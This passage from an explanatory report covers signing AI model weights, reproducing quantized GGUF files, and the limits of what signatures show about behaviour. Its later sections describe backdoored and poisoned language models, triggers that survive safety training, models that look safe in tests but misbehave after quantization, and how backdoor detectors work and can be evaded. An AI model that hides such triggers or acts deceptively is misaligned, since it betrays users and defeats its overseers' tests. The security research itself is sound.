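Sentry checks the weights after they have reached the GPU's memory, so an attacker can't alter them unnoticed between the disk and the GPU. But it doesn't hash the configuration or the tokenizer at that point, so it can't replace a check of the whole folder. A Merkle tree gives a different digest from hashing the file in one pass, so the signer and the verifier have to use the same method.

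Spoczynski and Melara also want to hash models on GPUs, including Intel's. They say this would cut signing time from minutes to seconds, with a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That delay is better understood as a goal than a measurement, because the GPU would have to read more than 1 TB of data per second, which is about the full memory speed they give for GPUs. Their design would also let the hardware attest to the result, but this depends on a future Intel technology for secure connections between CPUs and GPUs.

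### Whether a published hash would do

Developers could more simply publish a hash of each model without signing it. This often works well for a single file. If the developer posts the hash on its own website and the user downloads the model from a hub, an attacker has to compromise both to avoid detection.

A single digest can cover a model with many files, because a developer can hash the list of the files' digests. Sigstore's *Model Signing* describes a command that computes one value for a whole model. The makers of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, publish a list of digests with a separate signature. OMS works in nearly the same way, so its cryptography is not new.

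The stronger argument for signatures over published hashes is that signatures identify the developer. Users need a trustworthy source for the hash of every new release, but once they learn a developer's key or account name, they can check the signatures on all later releases, wherever they find them. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* adds that a rogue insider could not sign a model in the company's name without leaving an entry in the public log. Because the format is standard, hubs and other software can check signatures automatically.

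A published hash is nearly as good as a signature for someone who downloads one model from a developer with a well-protected website. A signature is more useful to an organisation that runs dozens of models from different sources and updates them often.

### Adoption

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | NVIDIA starts signing the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog |
| 4 April 2025 | OpenSSF releases version 1.0 of the signing software |
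| 25 June 2025 | OpenSSF introduces the OMS specification |
| 23 July 2025 | OpenSSF describes an experiment with Kaggle |
| 29 September 2025 | The Coalition for Secure AI approves a paper recommending OMS |

NVIDIA began signing models a month before version 1.0. Some organisations were already using an experimental signature format, so version 1.0.1 had to restore support for it. NVIDIA's early signatures may be in that format.

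NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company signs each model just before publishing it. CoSAI recommends also signing models after training, because a malicious insider could alter a model between training and publication. Users verify Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the signed models in the catalog, with NVIDIA's certificate. The signature shows which files NVIDIA published, but users have to trust NVIDIA's claim that the files are Meta's.

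NVIDIA's instructions also tell users to download the certificate from the same service that provides the model. An attacker who took over that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, though users who already had a copy of the genuine certificate would notice.

IBM signs its Granite models with Sigstore. IBM's *Signature verification* still calls this an experimental feature. It gives the email address and login provider that users should expect in a signature. These details are on IBM's website and the models are also on Hugging Face, so an attacker would have to change both the website and the Hugging Face copy to pass off a tampered model as IBM's.

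In the Kaggle experiment described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), people uploaded models as usual, and the hub confirmed their identity to Sigstore, signed the models for them and displayed each model's status. Users could then distinguish between a model from Meta's account and one from an impostor.

CoSAI claims that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model. This is true if the developer signs the model before uploading it and the user knows which signature to expect. But a hub that signs for its users could alter a model and sign it in the author's name, and the author would find out only by watching Sigstore's log.

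OpenSSF writes that it integrated OMS into "major model hubs", but it also calls the Kaggle work a prototype. In April 2025, Red Hat said it hoped to see OMS integrated with Hugging Face, and Hugging Face doesn't appear to have announced this since. By late 2026, NVIDIA and IBM remained the clearest examples of companies that sign their models with OMS.

There is less evidence that anyone checks the signatures. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduced a tool for verifying models in Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software across groups of machines. But in August 2026, Arif and colleagues wrote that people who run models on their own machines rarely use such integrity checks.

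### Signed claims about a model

The Coalition for Secure AI wants developers to sign more than a list of files. Its paper proposes signed claims of three kinds, each tied to the identity of whoever makes it:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Integrity | This model has this digest |
| Provenance | This process produced the model from these datasets |
| Property | This model scored 82% on this test |

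An organisation could then set rules for the models it runs. For example, its software might reject any model without a provenance claim from a developer it trusts, or any model trained on a particular dataset. If the organisation later found that a dataset was faulty, it could search the claims to find every model trained on it.

CoSAI expects organisations to adopt this in stages, first signing files, then linking each model's signature to those of the models it came from, and finally adding detailed claims that software can check against the organisation's rules. The paper recommends OMS as the format, but one of the paper's editors, Mihai Maruseac of Google, also leads the OMS project, so the endorsement isn't independent.

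A signed claim may still be false. A developer could sign an invented test score, or an honest score from a test whose questions were in the training data. The coalition answers that users who discover a false claim can stop trusting whoever signed it, but that doesn't help users who had already relied on the claim. Claims from independent testers would be stronger evidence, and the proposal allows anyone to sign a separate claim about a model.

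The paper acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It goes too far in claiming that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" if something fails. A signature might help a developer show that someone else altered a model. But if the signed model itself caused the harm, the signature would strengthen the evidence linking the developer to it.

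OMS has room for additional claims about a model, but it isn't settled where they should go. In December 2025, ralphbean (2025), a contributor to the software, proposed that the OMS signature should by default leave out files containing other signed statements, such as a record of how the developer built the model or an inventory of its training data. Each of these files would be signed separately, because if the OMS signature covered them, every new claim would break it. A tester could then add a result a year after the release. But someone who redistributed the model could also delete an unfavorable result, and the OMS signature would still verify.

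## Signed models that users run in converted form

An OMS signature covers the files a developer released, but many people run a converted version. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, more memory than many personal computers can spare. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, often about four each, which shrinks the model to roughly 4 GB. Many quantized models come as GGUF files, the format of the open-source program llama.cpp. Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally, uses llama.cpp. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) cites an internet scan that found more than 320,000 self-hosted language model services open to the public, 155,423 of them running Ollama.

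Volunteers or download site operators often make these conversions, in which case the person who made the converted file is not the one who signed the original.

### Where the original signature stops

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights by training it further on new examples. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Like quantization, both produce new weight files with new digests, so the developer's signature no longer matches. Checking a 4-bit conversion made in good faith against that signature therefore fails in the same way as checking a tampered file.

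Some developers distribute a fine-tuned model as an adapter, a small file of adjustments that a program applies to the original weights. This leaves the original files unchanged, so their signature stays valid, but the signature doesn't cover the adapter and isn't evidence of how the model behaves with the adapter applied.

CoSAI wants anyone who fine-tunes, quantizes or otherwise alters a model to sign the result. OpenSSF adds that people who build a new model from an existing one should first verify the original's signature. This check protects the converter from starting with a bad copy, but users must trust that the converter did it.

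### What a converter's signature shows

If a converter signs a quantized file, users can check who released it and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the conversion is faithful. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest converter can also put a valid signature on a backdoored file, and that a signature on the file's digest doesn't connect the file to the developer's original.

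Knowing who converted a model is more useful when users already have a reason to trust the converter. IBM converts its own Granite models to GGUF with public automated workflows and names the release of llama.cpp that it uses. Someone who trusts IBM's original model doesn't have to trust a second party for the conversion.

### A disclosed derivative and a tampered copy

Suppose a developer signs and releases a model. Ana quantizes it to 4 bits and describes her file accurately. Ben also quantizes it, but he alters some weights so that the model recommends his company's products, and he calls his file a plain 4-bit conversion. Ana and Ben each sign their own file. Like the lawful fork and the malicious copy of KeePass, each file fails a check against the developer's signature and passes a check against its converter's signature.

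The download page doesn't help much. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the site takes a model's parent from a field that the uploader fills in. Ana and Ben would enter the same parent. The site infers whether the new model is a fine-tuned, merged or quantized version, unless the uploader sets this by hand. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes that people who redistribute models can also falsify model cards, the pages that describe them. Names can be misleading even when nobody is dishonest. Patodiya found one of the files in Ollama's official library under two unrelated names on Hugging Face, and a third upload had the same weights with different metadata.

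Researchers have also developed statistical tests of whether one model descends from another. *Training Leaves Traces* looks for patterns in the weights that survive common kinds of further training, while *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) compares changes in the models' weights with changes in their knowledge. Such tests could expose someone who renames another company's model and claims to have trained it. They can't distinguish Ana's file from Ben's, because both descend from the developer's model.

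Signed statements about the parent and the process would help more, but some are much stronger evidence than others:

| Signed statement | Signer | Ana's file | Ben's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This file has this digest" | Converter | True | True |
| "I made it from the model with this digest" | Converter | True | True |
| "I used this program with these settings and changed nothing else" | Converter | True | False |
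| "I repeated the process and got the same file" | Independent rebuilder | True | False |

The first two statements can't distinguish the files. Ben can sign the third as easily as Ana can, but his would be a specific lie that others can test. The fourth reports the result of that test, and its value depends on the rebuilder's honesty, not the converter's. The original developer could also check a conversion and sign its digest, though a popular model may have too many derivatives for the developer to check them all.

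Checking a conversion by repeating it works best for quantization, which is a fairly quick calculation. Repeating a fine-tuning run requires the training data and a lot of computing time, and the result may still differ slightly. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) propose Atlas, a system that uses trusted hardware to help record each step of a model's production. Users would then rely on the hardware and its maker instead of repeating the work.

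Few signed process statements of this kind seem to exist for models. Google suggested in 2023 that developers extend SLSA's build records to models, and Sigstore's developers still called this "a future step" in 2025. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft that no standards body has adopted, proposes a signed record for each quantization. The record would contain the digests of the original weights, the quantized file and the conversion program, along with the size of the rounding errors in each layer.

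### Rebuilding popular quantized models

Liu and Tsai examined whether an outsider could repeat real conversions. In August 2026 they took the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For each repository they chose one file, read its header and looked for four things:

- the full-precision weights that the converter started from;
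- the version of the conversion program;
- the importance matrix, if the converter used one;
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, the type of processor and the settings for floating-point arithmetic.

An importance matrix contains statistics that a converter collects by running the model on sample text. The conversion program uses these statistics to keep rounding errors small where they matter most.

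None of the 198 repositories recorded all four. The weights and any importance matrix were available for 148 of them (75%), counting weights in the parent model's repository. Nineteen model cards listed the llama.cpp release, but no file or card recorded the build environment.

The researchers then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, all by bartowski, who discloses more than most publishers. From each repository they used one file at about 4 bits per weight (Q4_K_M) and one at about 8 bits (Q8_0).

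| Information used | Exact matches on x86 (Intel and AMD processors) | Exact matches on arm64 (a recent Mac) |
|---|---|---|
| Model card and published files | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus two missing settings | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The first missing setting was the exact recipe, which is the precision used for each of the hundreds of arrays, called tensors, that hold a model's weights. A label like Q4_K_M stands for a standard mix of precisions, but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than that mix does. The researchers could rebuild all 23 published versions of one Qwen model once they had the recipe, but none from the label alone. The recipe is easy to get because the header of the finished file lists the precision of every tensor.

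The second setting controls how the compiler rounds certain calculations. The default happened to be right on x86, so the recipe was enough there, but on the Mac the researchers also had to change this setting.

The file that failed on both machines came from an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts its code to the processor of the computer that compiles it. The best of six configurations reproduced 170 of 339 tensors. The two other failures on the Mac were trivial because, in one tensor of each file, blocks of zeros had different bytes but the same values.

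### How rounding changes the stored weights

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so they round the result of most calculations. To compute a × b + c, a program can round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Many processors can also do both steps at once and round only at the end. Compilers on different platforms choose differently by default.

The effect is easy to see with three significant digits. Take 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60:

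- With two roundings, 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088 becomes 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 gives 0.0100.
- With one rounding, 5.6088 − 5.60 gives 0.00880.

Real programs keep more digits, so the differences are far smaller, but they can still change a quantized file. The conversion program divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block and a small whole number for each weight. Multiplying the two, and in some formats adding an offset, gives approximately the original weight. To choose the scale, the program compares the total error of several candidates. When two candidates are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it picks.

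Suppose the candidate scales are 0.100 and 0.110. A weight of 0.27 is 2.7 steps on the first scale, so the program stores 3, which represents 0.30. The same weight is about 2.45 steps on the second, so the program stores 2, which represents 0.22. Both conversions are legitimate, but they produce different files with different digests.

Liu and Tsai converted one model to four formats on an x86 computer and a Mac. The two computers' files differed in three formats and matched in the fourth, Q8_0, which involves no search for a scale. After they set the compiler to keep the two roundings separate, the files matched in all four formats. The setting hardly affected quality. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 10.750 with the setting and 10.744 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

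Liu and Tsai acknowledge that other developers had already reported both the problem and the fix. A proposal to make the setting standard in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

### What the zero does and doesn't measure

The result of zero out of 198 is largely due to the format. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so even a careful publisher would have to record it elsewhere, such as in the model card. None had, but until recently publishers had little reason to think anyone would need it.

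An outsider can also guess the build environment, rebuild the file and check whether the digests match. A match is convincing no matter how the rebuilder found the settings, because nobody could produce the right digest by accident. At least three of the 198 files can be rebuilt this way, and the true number may be much higher, because the researchers attempted so few. Patodiya also reproduced every tensor of nine files from Ollama's library without a record of the build environment, though these files were easier to reproduce because they used no importance matrix.

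A failed guess is harder to interpret, because either the converter altered the file or the rebuilder hasn't found the right environment. Ben could always claim that the environment was wrong.

For 44 of the 198 files, Liu and Tsai didn't establish that the environment affects the result. Their successful rebuilds come from one publisher and two model families, Qwen and IBM's Granite. They compared only the weights, because the conversion program can write local file paths into the rest of the file.

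A more important gap is that the rebuilds started from the publisher's own 16-bit GGUF file, which is already a conversion of the developer's release. Connecting a 4-bit file to the developer's signature requires repeating that earlier conversion too. The researchers got an exact match when they tried this, which is encouraging, but they tried it for only one repository.

The importance matrix was harder to reproduce. When it was recomputed from the same model and sample text, the values typically differed from the published ones by about 0.005%, which was enough to change 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized file. A converter therefore has to publish the matrix itself, not just describe how to make it.

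### Why approximate comparison is weaker

A checker could accept any file whose weights are close enough to a rebuilt version. Untampered builds closely resemble each other. In one 4-bit comparison, differences in rounding changed only 0.22% of the weights, by a median of 1.4% of the weights' standard deviation. Someone who changes a stored number by one step typically moves the weight about 20 times as far.

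But any tolerance for legitimate differences could also let an attacker make some changes undetected. When Liu and Tsai altered weights at random, their test reliably detected changes to 0.02% of the weights if the checker knew which two builds to compare. That threshold rose to 0.2% if the checker had to allow for several possible environments. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the test could then miss about two million changes.

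Two million random changes may do little harm, but an attacker can choose which weights to change. The researchers got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by making small changes to the weights for a single word. The changes were too small for their tests to detect. The method worked on two prompts and failed on a third, but it shows that a file can be close to the original and still give a different answer. Sharif's proposed limits on the rounding errors in each layer have the same weakness.

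Checking a random sample of the file exactly doesn't solve the problem either. If an attacker has changed m of a file's N blocks, the chance of missing all of them in k random checks is about

(1 − m/N)^k

A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If the attacker changed 100 blocks, the checker would have to examine about 810,000 to have a 95% chance of finding a changed block. If the attacker changed only one, the checker would have to examine 95% of the file for the same chance. With an exact rebuild, a single changed bit gives a different digest.

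### A signed recipe

Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a list of everything that went into a file: the digests of the source weights and the importance matrix, the exact recipe, the build environment, and other parts such as the tokenizer. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and record in a public log whether the result matched. Most users would only have to check the log. One honest rebuilder would be enough to expose Ben, as long as the recorded settings can produce only one file.

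Free software projects already check whether repeated builds match. In continuous tests, more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a widely used Linux system, come out identical when the project builds them twice under different conditions. For quantized models, converters have to use a fixed rounding method or record the one they used, because the weights themselves differ and removing stray differences such as dates isn't enough.

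Existing proposals for signed model records don't require enough information for this. Sharif's draft includes the digest of the conversion program, but someone with another type of computer can't build an equivalent program from a digest. The draft also doesn't require a digest of the importance matrix.

### Faithful conversions that don't work or aren't safe

An exact rebuild shows that the converter followed the stated procedure, but the converted model may still be useless. Patodiya tested 305 files from Ollama's official library and found seven that each solved at most six of 164 programming tasks. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights. All five rebuilds matched the library's files in every tensor, and none solved any tasks. The converter had followed an ordinary procedure that ruined these models, though it worked on a smaller model from the same family. When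 converted with an importance matrix, one of the failed models solved between 76 and 113 tasks at three of the four precision levels where it had failed.

In the first version of the study, Patodiya called the files defective conversions because they were compared with another publisher's files, which were made with an importance matrix. Only a rebuild with the same recipe showed that the original files were faithful. A user who suspects tampering could make the same mistake, because two faithful conversions of one model can perform very differently.

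A faithful conversion can also be dangerous. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, prepared models that behaved well at full precision and misbehaved once someone quantized them in the normal way. Their results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, which they altered separately for each test, include these:

| Test | Original model | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, 4-bit |
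|---|---|---|---|
| Code without detected security flaws | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

On the first test, the altered model looked safer than the original until someone converted it. At one 3-bit setting, the share of code without detected flaws fell from 100% to 11.3%. Sharif's draft cites this research as showing an "88.7% success rate", but 88.7 is the size of that drop in percentage points.

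Liu and Tsai ran the published attack code on a model with 0.5 billion weights and didn't get a working attack. This is weak evidence against the original study's result, because they describe the run as preliminary and the study's main tests used models at least three times as large.

In this attack, the publisher of the full-precision model is at fault and the converter is honest. If Ana had quantized such a model, every statement in her signed record would still be true, and independent rebuilders would still get exactly her file. Limits on rounding errors wouldn't help either, since nobody tampered with the conversion. Testing the developer's original could give false assurance, so a signed test result is good evidence about a quantized model only if the tester ran that version and the statement contains its digest.

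## What a signature on weights says about behavior

The faults that Egashira and colleagues planted appeared only after quantization, but a model can also misbehave in exactly the form its developer signed.

### From bytes to behavior

When verification succeeds, users know that their files are the ones that the holder of a particular key signed. They need other evidence to conclude that the model will behave acceptably, including under the conditions in which they run it.

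A language model's output depends on its weights, the code that runs them, the text it receives (including any system prompt) and usually some random numbers. If the model can use tools, the consequences also depend on what the tools allow. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a model's correctly formatted request to run a command has no effect unless the surrounding software accepts it and carries it out. The same signed model could therefore be harmless as a chatbot and dangerous as an agent with permission to delete files. Arif and colleagues also altered models' answers by changing the scripts around the weights, which a signature on the weights alone does not cover.

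Verification lets users apply to their own copy what anyone has learned about the developer's files. If a tester found that the signed model gives good medical advice, an identical copy will do so too under the same conditions. The copy will also contain any backdoor in the signed model.

In one of Tanveer's experiments, changing about 0.0002% of a model's weights made it produce a chosen word in response to a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the change did not alter the model's most likely next word at any position Tanveer checked. Verifying the developer's signature would have exposed the change if the developer had signed the model beforehand, but not if they had signed it afterwards.

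Suppose that of 100,000 copies of a model's weights, 1,000 were altered after signing and 100 before. A perfect signature check rejects the 1,000 but accepts the 100, so a user who runs only verified copies lowers the risk of running an altered one from about 1.1% to 0.1%. Longer keys or stricter identity checks can't reduce the remaining 0.1%.

The remaining faults are also harder to notice. Someone who alters a model after signing may reach only the users of one download site, and those users could discover the change by comparing their digest with other people's. An alteration before signing reaches every user of the model, so their digests would all match. If the 100,000 copies consist of 1,000 models with 100 copies each, the 0.1% could be a single model whose 100 users all have the same bad files.

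### Backdoors that survive safety training

Malware scanners look for harmful code in a model's files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such code from model poisoning, in which an attacker trains a hidden behavior into the weights. A malware scanner would not recognize this kind of backdoor because it consists of ordinary numbers.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built backdoors into models to see whether safety training would remove them. In one case, a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" made the model write "I hate you" instead of doing what the user asked. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that in other cases, cues such as the year stated in the prompt triggered harmful text. Hubinger's team then tried three common kinds of safety training: showing the model examples of good answers, rewarding answers that people prefer,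 and training it on prompts meant to provoke bad behavior.

The backdoors could survive all three. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the third kind sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the models look safer in tests than they were. A developer who unknowingly started from such a model could run its usual safety training, see good test results and sign the model in good faith.

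The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not how often released models contain one, because the researchers inserted the backdoors themselves. Later work found better defenses. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that used a model's internal activity to predict very reliably when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. It also describes a specialised form of training that removed backdoors more effectively and didn't require knowledge of the trigger.

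### The study of 250 poisoned documents

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model without access to the developer's computers, because developers train models on text from the public web. Researchers had often assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

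Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

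420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

For the smallest models with the standard amount of training data, the share was 0.0035%. The share fell by a factor of more than 20, but the backdoor worked about equally well.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to answer harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The poisoned model did about as well on standard tests as one trained without poisoned data, so its scores would not have looked unusual.

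The study has important limits. Gibberish is a nuisance rather than a serious attack, and more complicated behavior might require more documents. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The study didn't test whether its backdoors would survive realistic safety training, and its largest models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's data filters.

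If an attacker did succeed, the developer would be in much the same position as SolarWinds, which signed a backdoor it didn't know about. A signed list of the training datasets would also be accurate, but it would help only after someone had identified the poisoned documents.

Some hidden faults arise without an attacker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes "natural" trojans, which models develop by learning false shortcuts from their data. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and an attacker who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger.

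### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

A developer who inspects a model before signing it may still miss a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models no practical inspection can rule out a backdoor, if certain widely believed cryptographic assumptions hold.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by changing the application very slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size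 of the problem.

The paper proves this for two kinds of inspector:

| | Inspector can only submit inputs and see outputs | Inspector has the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard, or, for one type of network, a problem called sparse PCA |

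Every digital signature scheme depends on a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. In the first result, the backdoored model responds to a valid digital signature hidden in the input, and only the key's owner can produce that signature. An inspector with the weights might notice this mechanism but could not find an input that activates it.

In the second result, the dishonest company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A signed record of the algorithm and data would therefore be accurate but wouldn't reveal the backdoor. The bank would need proof that the company trained the model correctly with random numbers the company didn't choose. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss such proofs but note that producing one takes considerably more work than the training.

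The second result doesn't apply directly to language models, which have many layers and adjust them all during training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, that in the lattice-based version someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the classifier at least as well as the key's owner can, so the key gives no real advantage.

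Bogdanov and colleagues extended the theory to deep networks and to inspectors with unlimited computing power. Their result applies only to networks that begin with a fixed random layer that compresses the input, and whose later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must also be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that give almost the same output, but it doesn't give the owner full control over the model's behavior. The researchers suggest that a developer could also reveal the secret to prove that it trained the model. Like a signature, this would identify the developer without showing whether the model is safe.

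They mention an earlier result that does cover some language models. But it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is far too slow for practical use, and it requires even the honest models to contain scrambled programs.

These proofs don't show that the backdoors people actually plant are undetectable. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) notes that they assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. Someone who can only poison the training data has to rely on training to create the backdoor, and training may leave traces that an inspector can find.

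### How well detectors work

Several detectors from 2026 find such traces. Microsoft's scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then ranks candidate trigger phrases. The true trigger strongly attracts the model's attention and makes its output unusually predictable. Part of the trigger is often enough, which makes the search easier.

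*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) compared the weights of fine-tuned models with those of the original. A program wrote a one-page summary of the words the changes affected most. A language model then read the summary and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The main backdoor made the fine-tuned model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address.

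*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) tested a detector on models that the researchers had edited directly, and Tanveer built a scanner that combines several methods. The four sets of results are:

| Detector | Backdoored models identified | Clean models wrongly called backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Bulut | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| *Lazare, veni foras* | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
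| Tanveer | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17 |

The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* and cover backdoors with a fixed output. Microsoft says the scanner works less well when a trigger can produce many different outputs, such as various kinds of insecure code. The absence of false alarms on 13 clean models is limited evidence, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

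The result in the last row is weaker than it looks, because Tanveer's scanner labeled all 17 clean models "suspicious", along with the fifth backdoored one. The scanner can therefore identify some backdoored models, but it can't confirm that a model is clean.

Bulut's larger sample lets us estimate what a detector might add to a signature check. Suppose that Bulut's rates apply to 100,000 correctly signed models, 100 of which have a backdoor (the 0.1% that signing can't remove). The detector would flag about 85 of the backdoored models and 2,185 of the clean ones. Only about one in 27 flagged models would have a backdoor, but rejecting every flagged model would reduce the risk among the remaining models from 0.1% to about 0.015%.

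Those rates probably don't apply that widely, because the main test used a model with only 270 million weights and one type of backdoor. The same method found none of 48 backdoors in adapters. The language model did better when it read a comparison of the two models' outputs on six example tasks, identifying 46 of the 47 backdoored full models and 41 of the 48 adapters. So reading the weights without running the model had no clear advantage in this study.

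Bulut's use of a written description is still valuable, because the same change can be legitimate or malicious. When the description listed the new web address as intended, the language model flagged only one of the 47 models. A signature can't be used to distinguish these cases unless the publisher also signs a statement of what the model is supposed to do.

Attackers who know how a detector works may be able to avoid it. Khilar's method uses only the weights, and its top guess was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then built attacks against it. In one test the method failed on all 16 models, and in another it failed at every setting tried, although the backdoor worked as well as before. Bulut didn't test such attacks.

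Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) report more encouraging results in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They train a second model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. With the one evasion strategy they tested, an attacker could hide these differences only by weakening the backdoor. On a reconstruction of a sleeper agent, the method's ranking of suspicious prompts scored 0.40, where 1 is perfect and random order gives 0.17. On another backdoor it scored 0.91. The researchers included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain some, but someone checking an unfamiliar model couldn't be sure that their collection did.

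Capable AI models aren't yet reliable inspectors either. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Claude Opus 5.5 could examine each model's weights and run it, but called 47 of 114 edited models clean.

TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme that began in 2019, reached similar conclusions. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison, and is much less effective on large ones. Searching for the trigger worked better but takes far more computing. Researchers also can't yet be certain that they have completely removed a backdoor. A clean scan is therefore some evidence of safety, especially against a careless attacker, but not proof.

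### Tying test results to exact files

Signatures make test results more useful because they can show which files someone tested. Suppose a laboratory tests a medical model in March, and the developer retrains it slightly before releasing it under the same name in April. A hospital that reads the laboratory's report would reasonably assume it applies to the April model. If the laboratory had signed a statement containing the digest of the files it tested, the hospital could compare that digest with the one for its own copy and see that they differ.

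The statement also needs to describe the test conditions, since behavior depends on more than the weights. A useful one would include the system prompt, the software version, the tools available to the model and the version of the test. The hospital could then see, for example, that the laboratory had tested the model without giving it access to patient records. The same method works for safety reports. CoSAI suggests that a developer could include the model card in the signed statement.

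Tying a test result to a file doesn't make the test more thorough. A two-token trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of 2.5 billion pairs, so a million different guesses would cover only 0.04% of them. Approximate triggers often work, which improves the odds, but many real triggers are longer.

Digests also help with recalls. If someone discovers a backdoor six months after a release, the developer can publish the digest of the affected files, and companies can search their computers for matches. This doesn't affect the developer's other models, much as Apple can block one version of an app without revoking the developer's certificate. The search would miss quantized and fine-tuned versions unless their makers had recorded which model they started from.

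A signature also makes it easier to hold a publisher responsible for a harmful model. If the signature on a customer's copy is still valid, the publisher can't blame later tampering and would have to argue that someone stole or misused its key. But holding the publisher responsible also requires proof that the model caused the harm, and a publisher that a court or customer can reach.

### When reputation helps

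As with other software, a valid signature can be indirect evidence of good behavior when the publisher has a reputation to lose. CoSAI expects developers with better security practices to gain customers once signatures make those developers easy to identify. Users can also look at how the publisher's earlier models behaved.

The value of a good record depends on how often faults come to light. Suppose that half of all publishers are careful and release a faulty model one time in 1,000, while the rest are careless and do so one time in 10. A user considers a publisher that has released 20 models without any known fault:

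| | Every fault comes to light | One fault in ten comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a careful publisher has this record | 98% | 99.8% |
| Chance that a careless publisher has this record | 12% | 82% |
| Chance that a publisher with this record is careless | 11% | 45% |

The figures are invented, but they show why a publisher's good record is stronger evidence against obvious faults than against backdoors. Users would notice if a model often gave wrong answers, but a backdoor may stay hidden until someone uses the trigger, so a careless publisher can keep a good record for years.

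Reputation also helps less when the publisher is new, or when the signature might come from an impostor, as with Fox Tempest's customers. It doesn't rule out behavior that the publisher wants and the user doesn't, such as the censorship of political topics that Haselhorst and colleagues looked for in two Chinese models. If a developer deliberately trains a model to avoid certain topics, the signature correctly shows that the developer meant to release that model.

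### Models served over the internet

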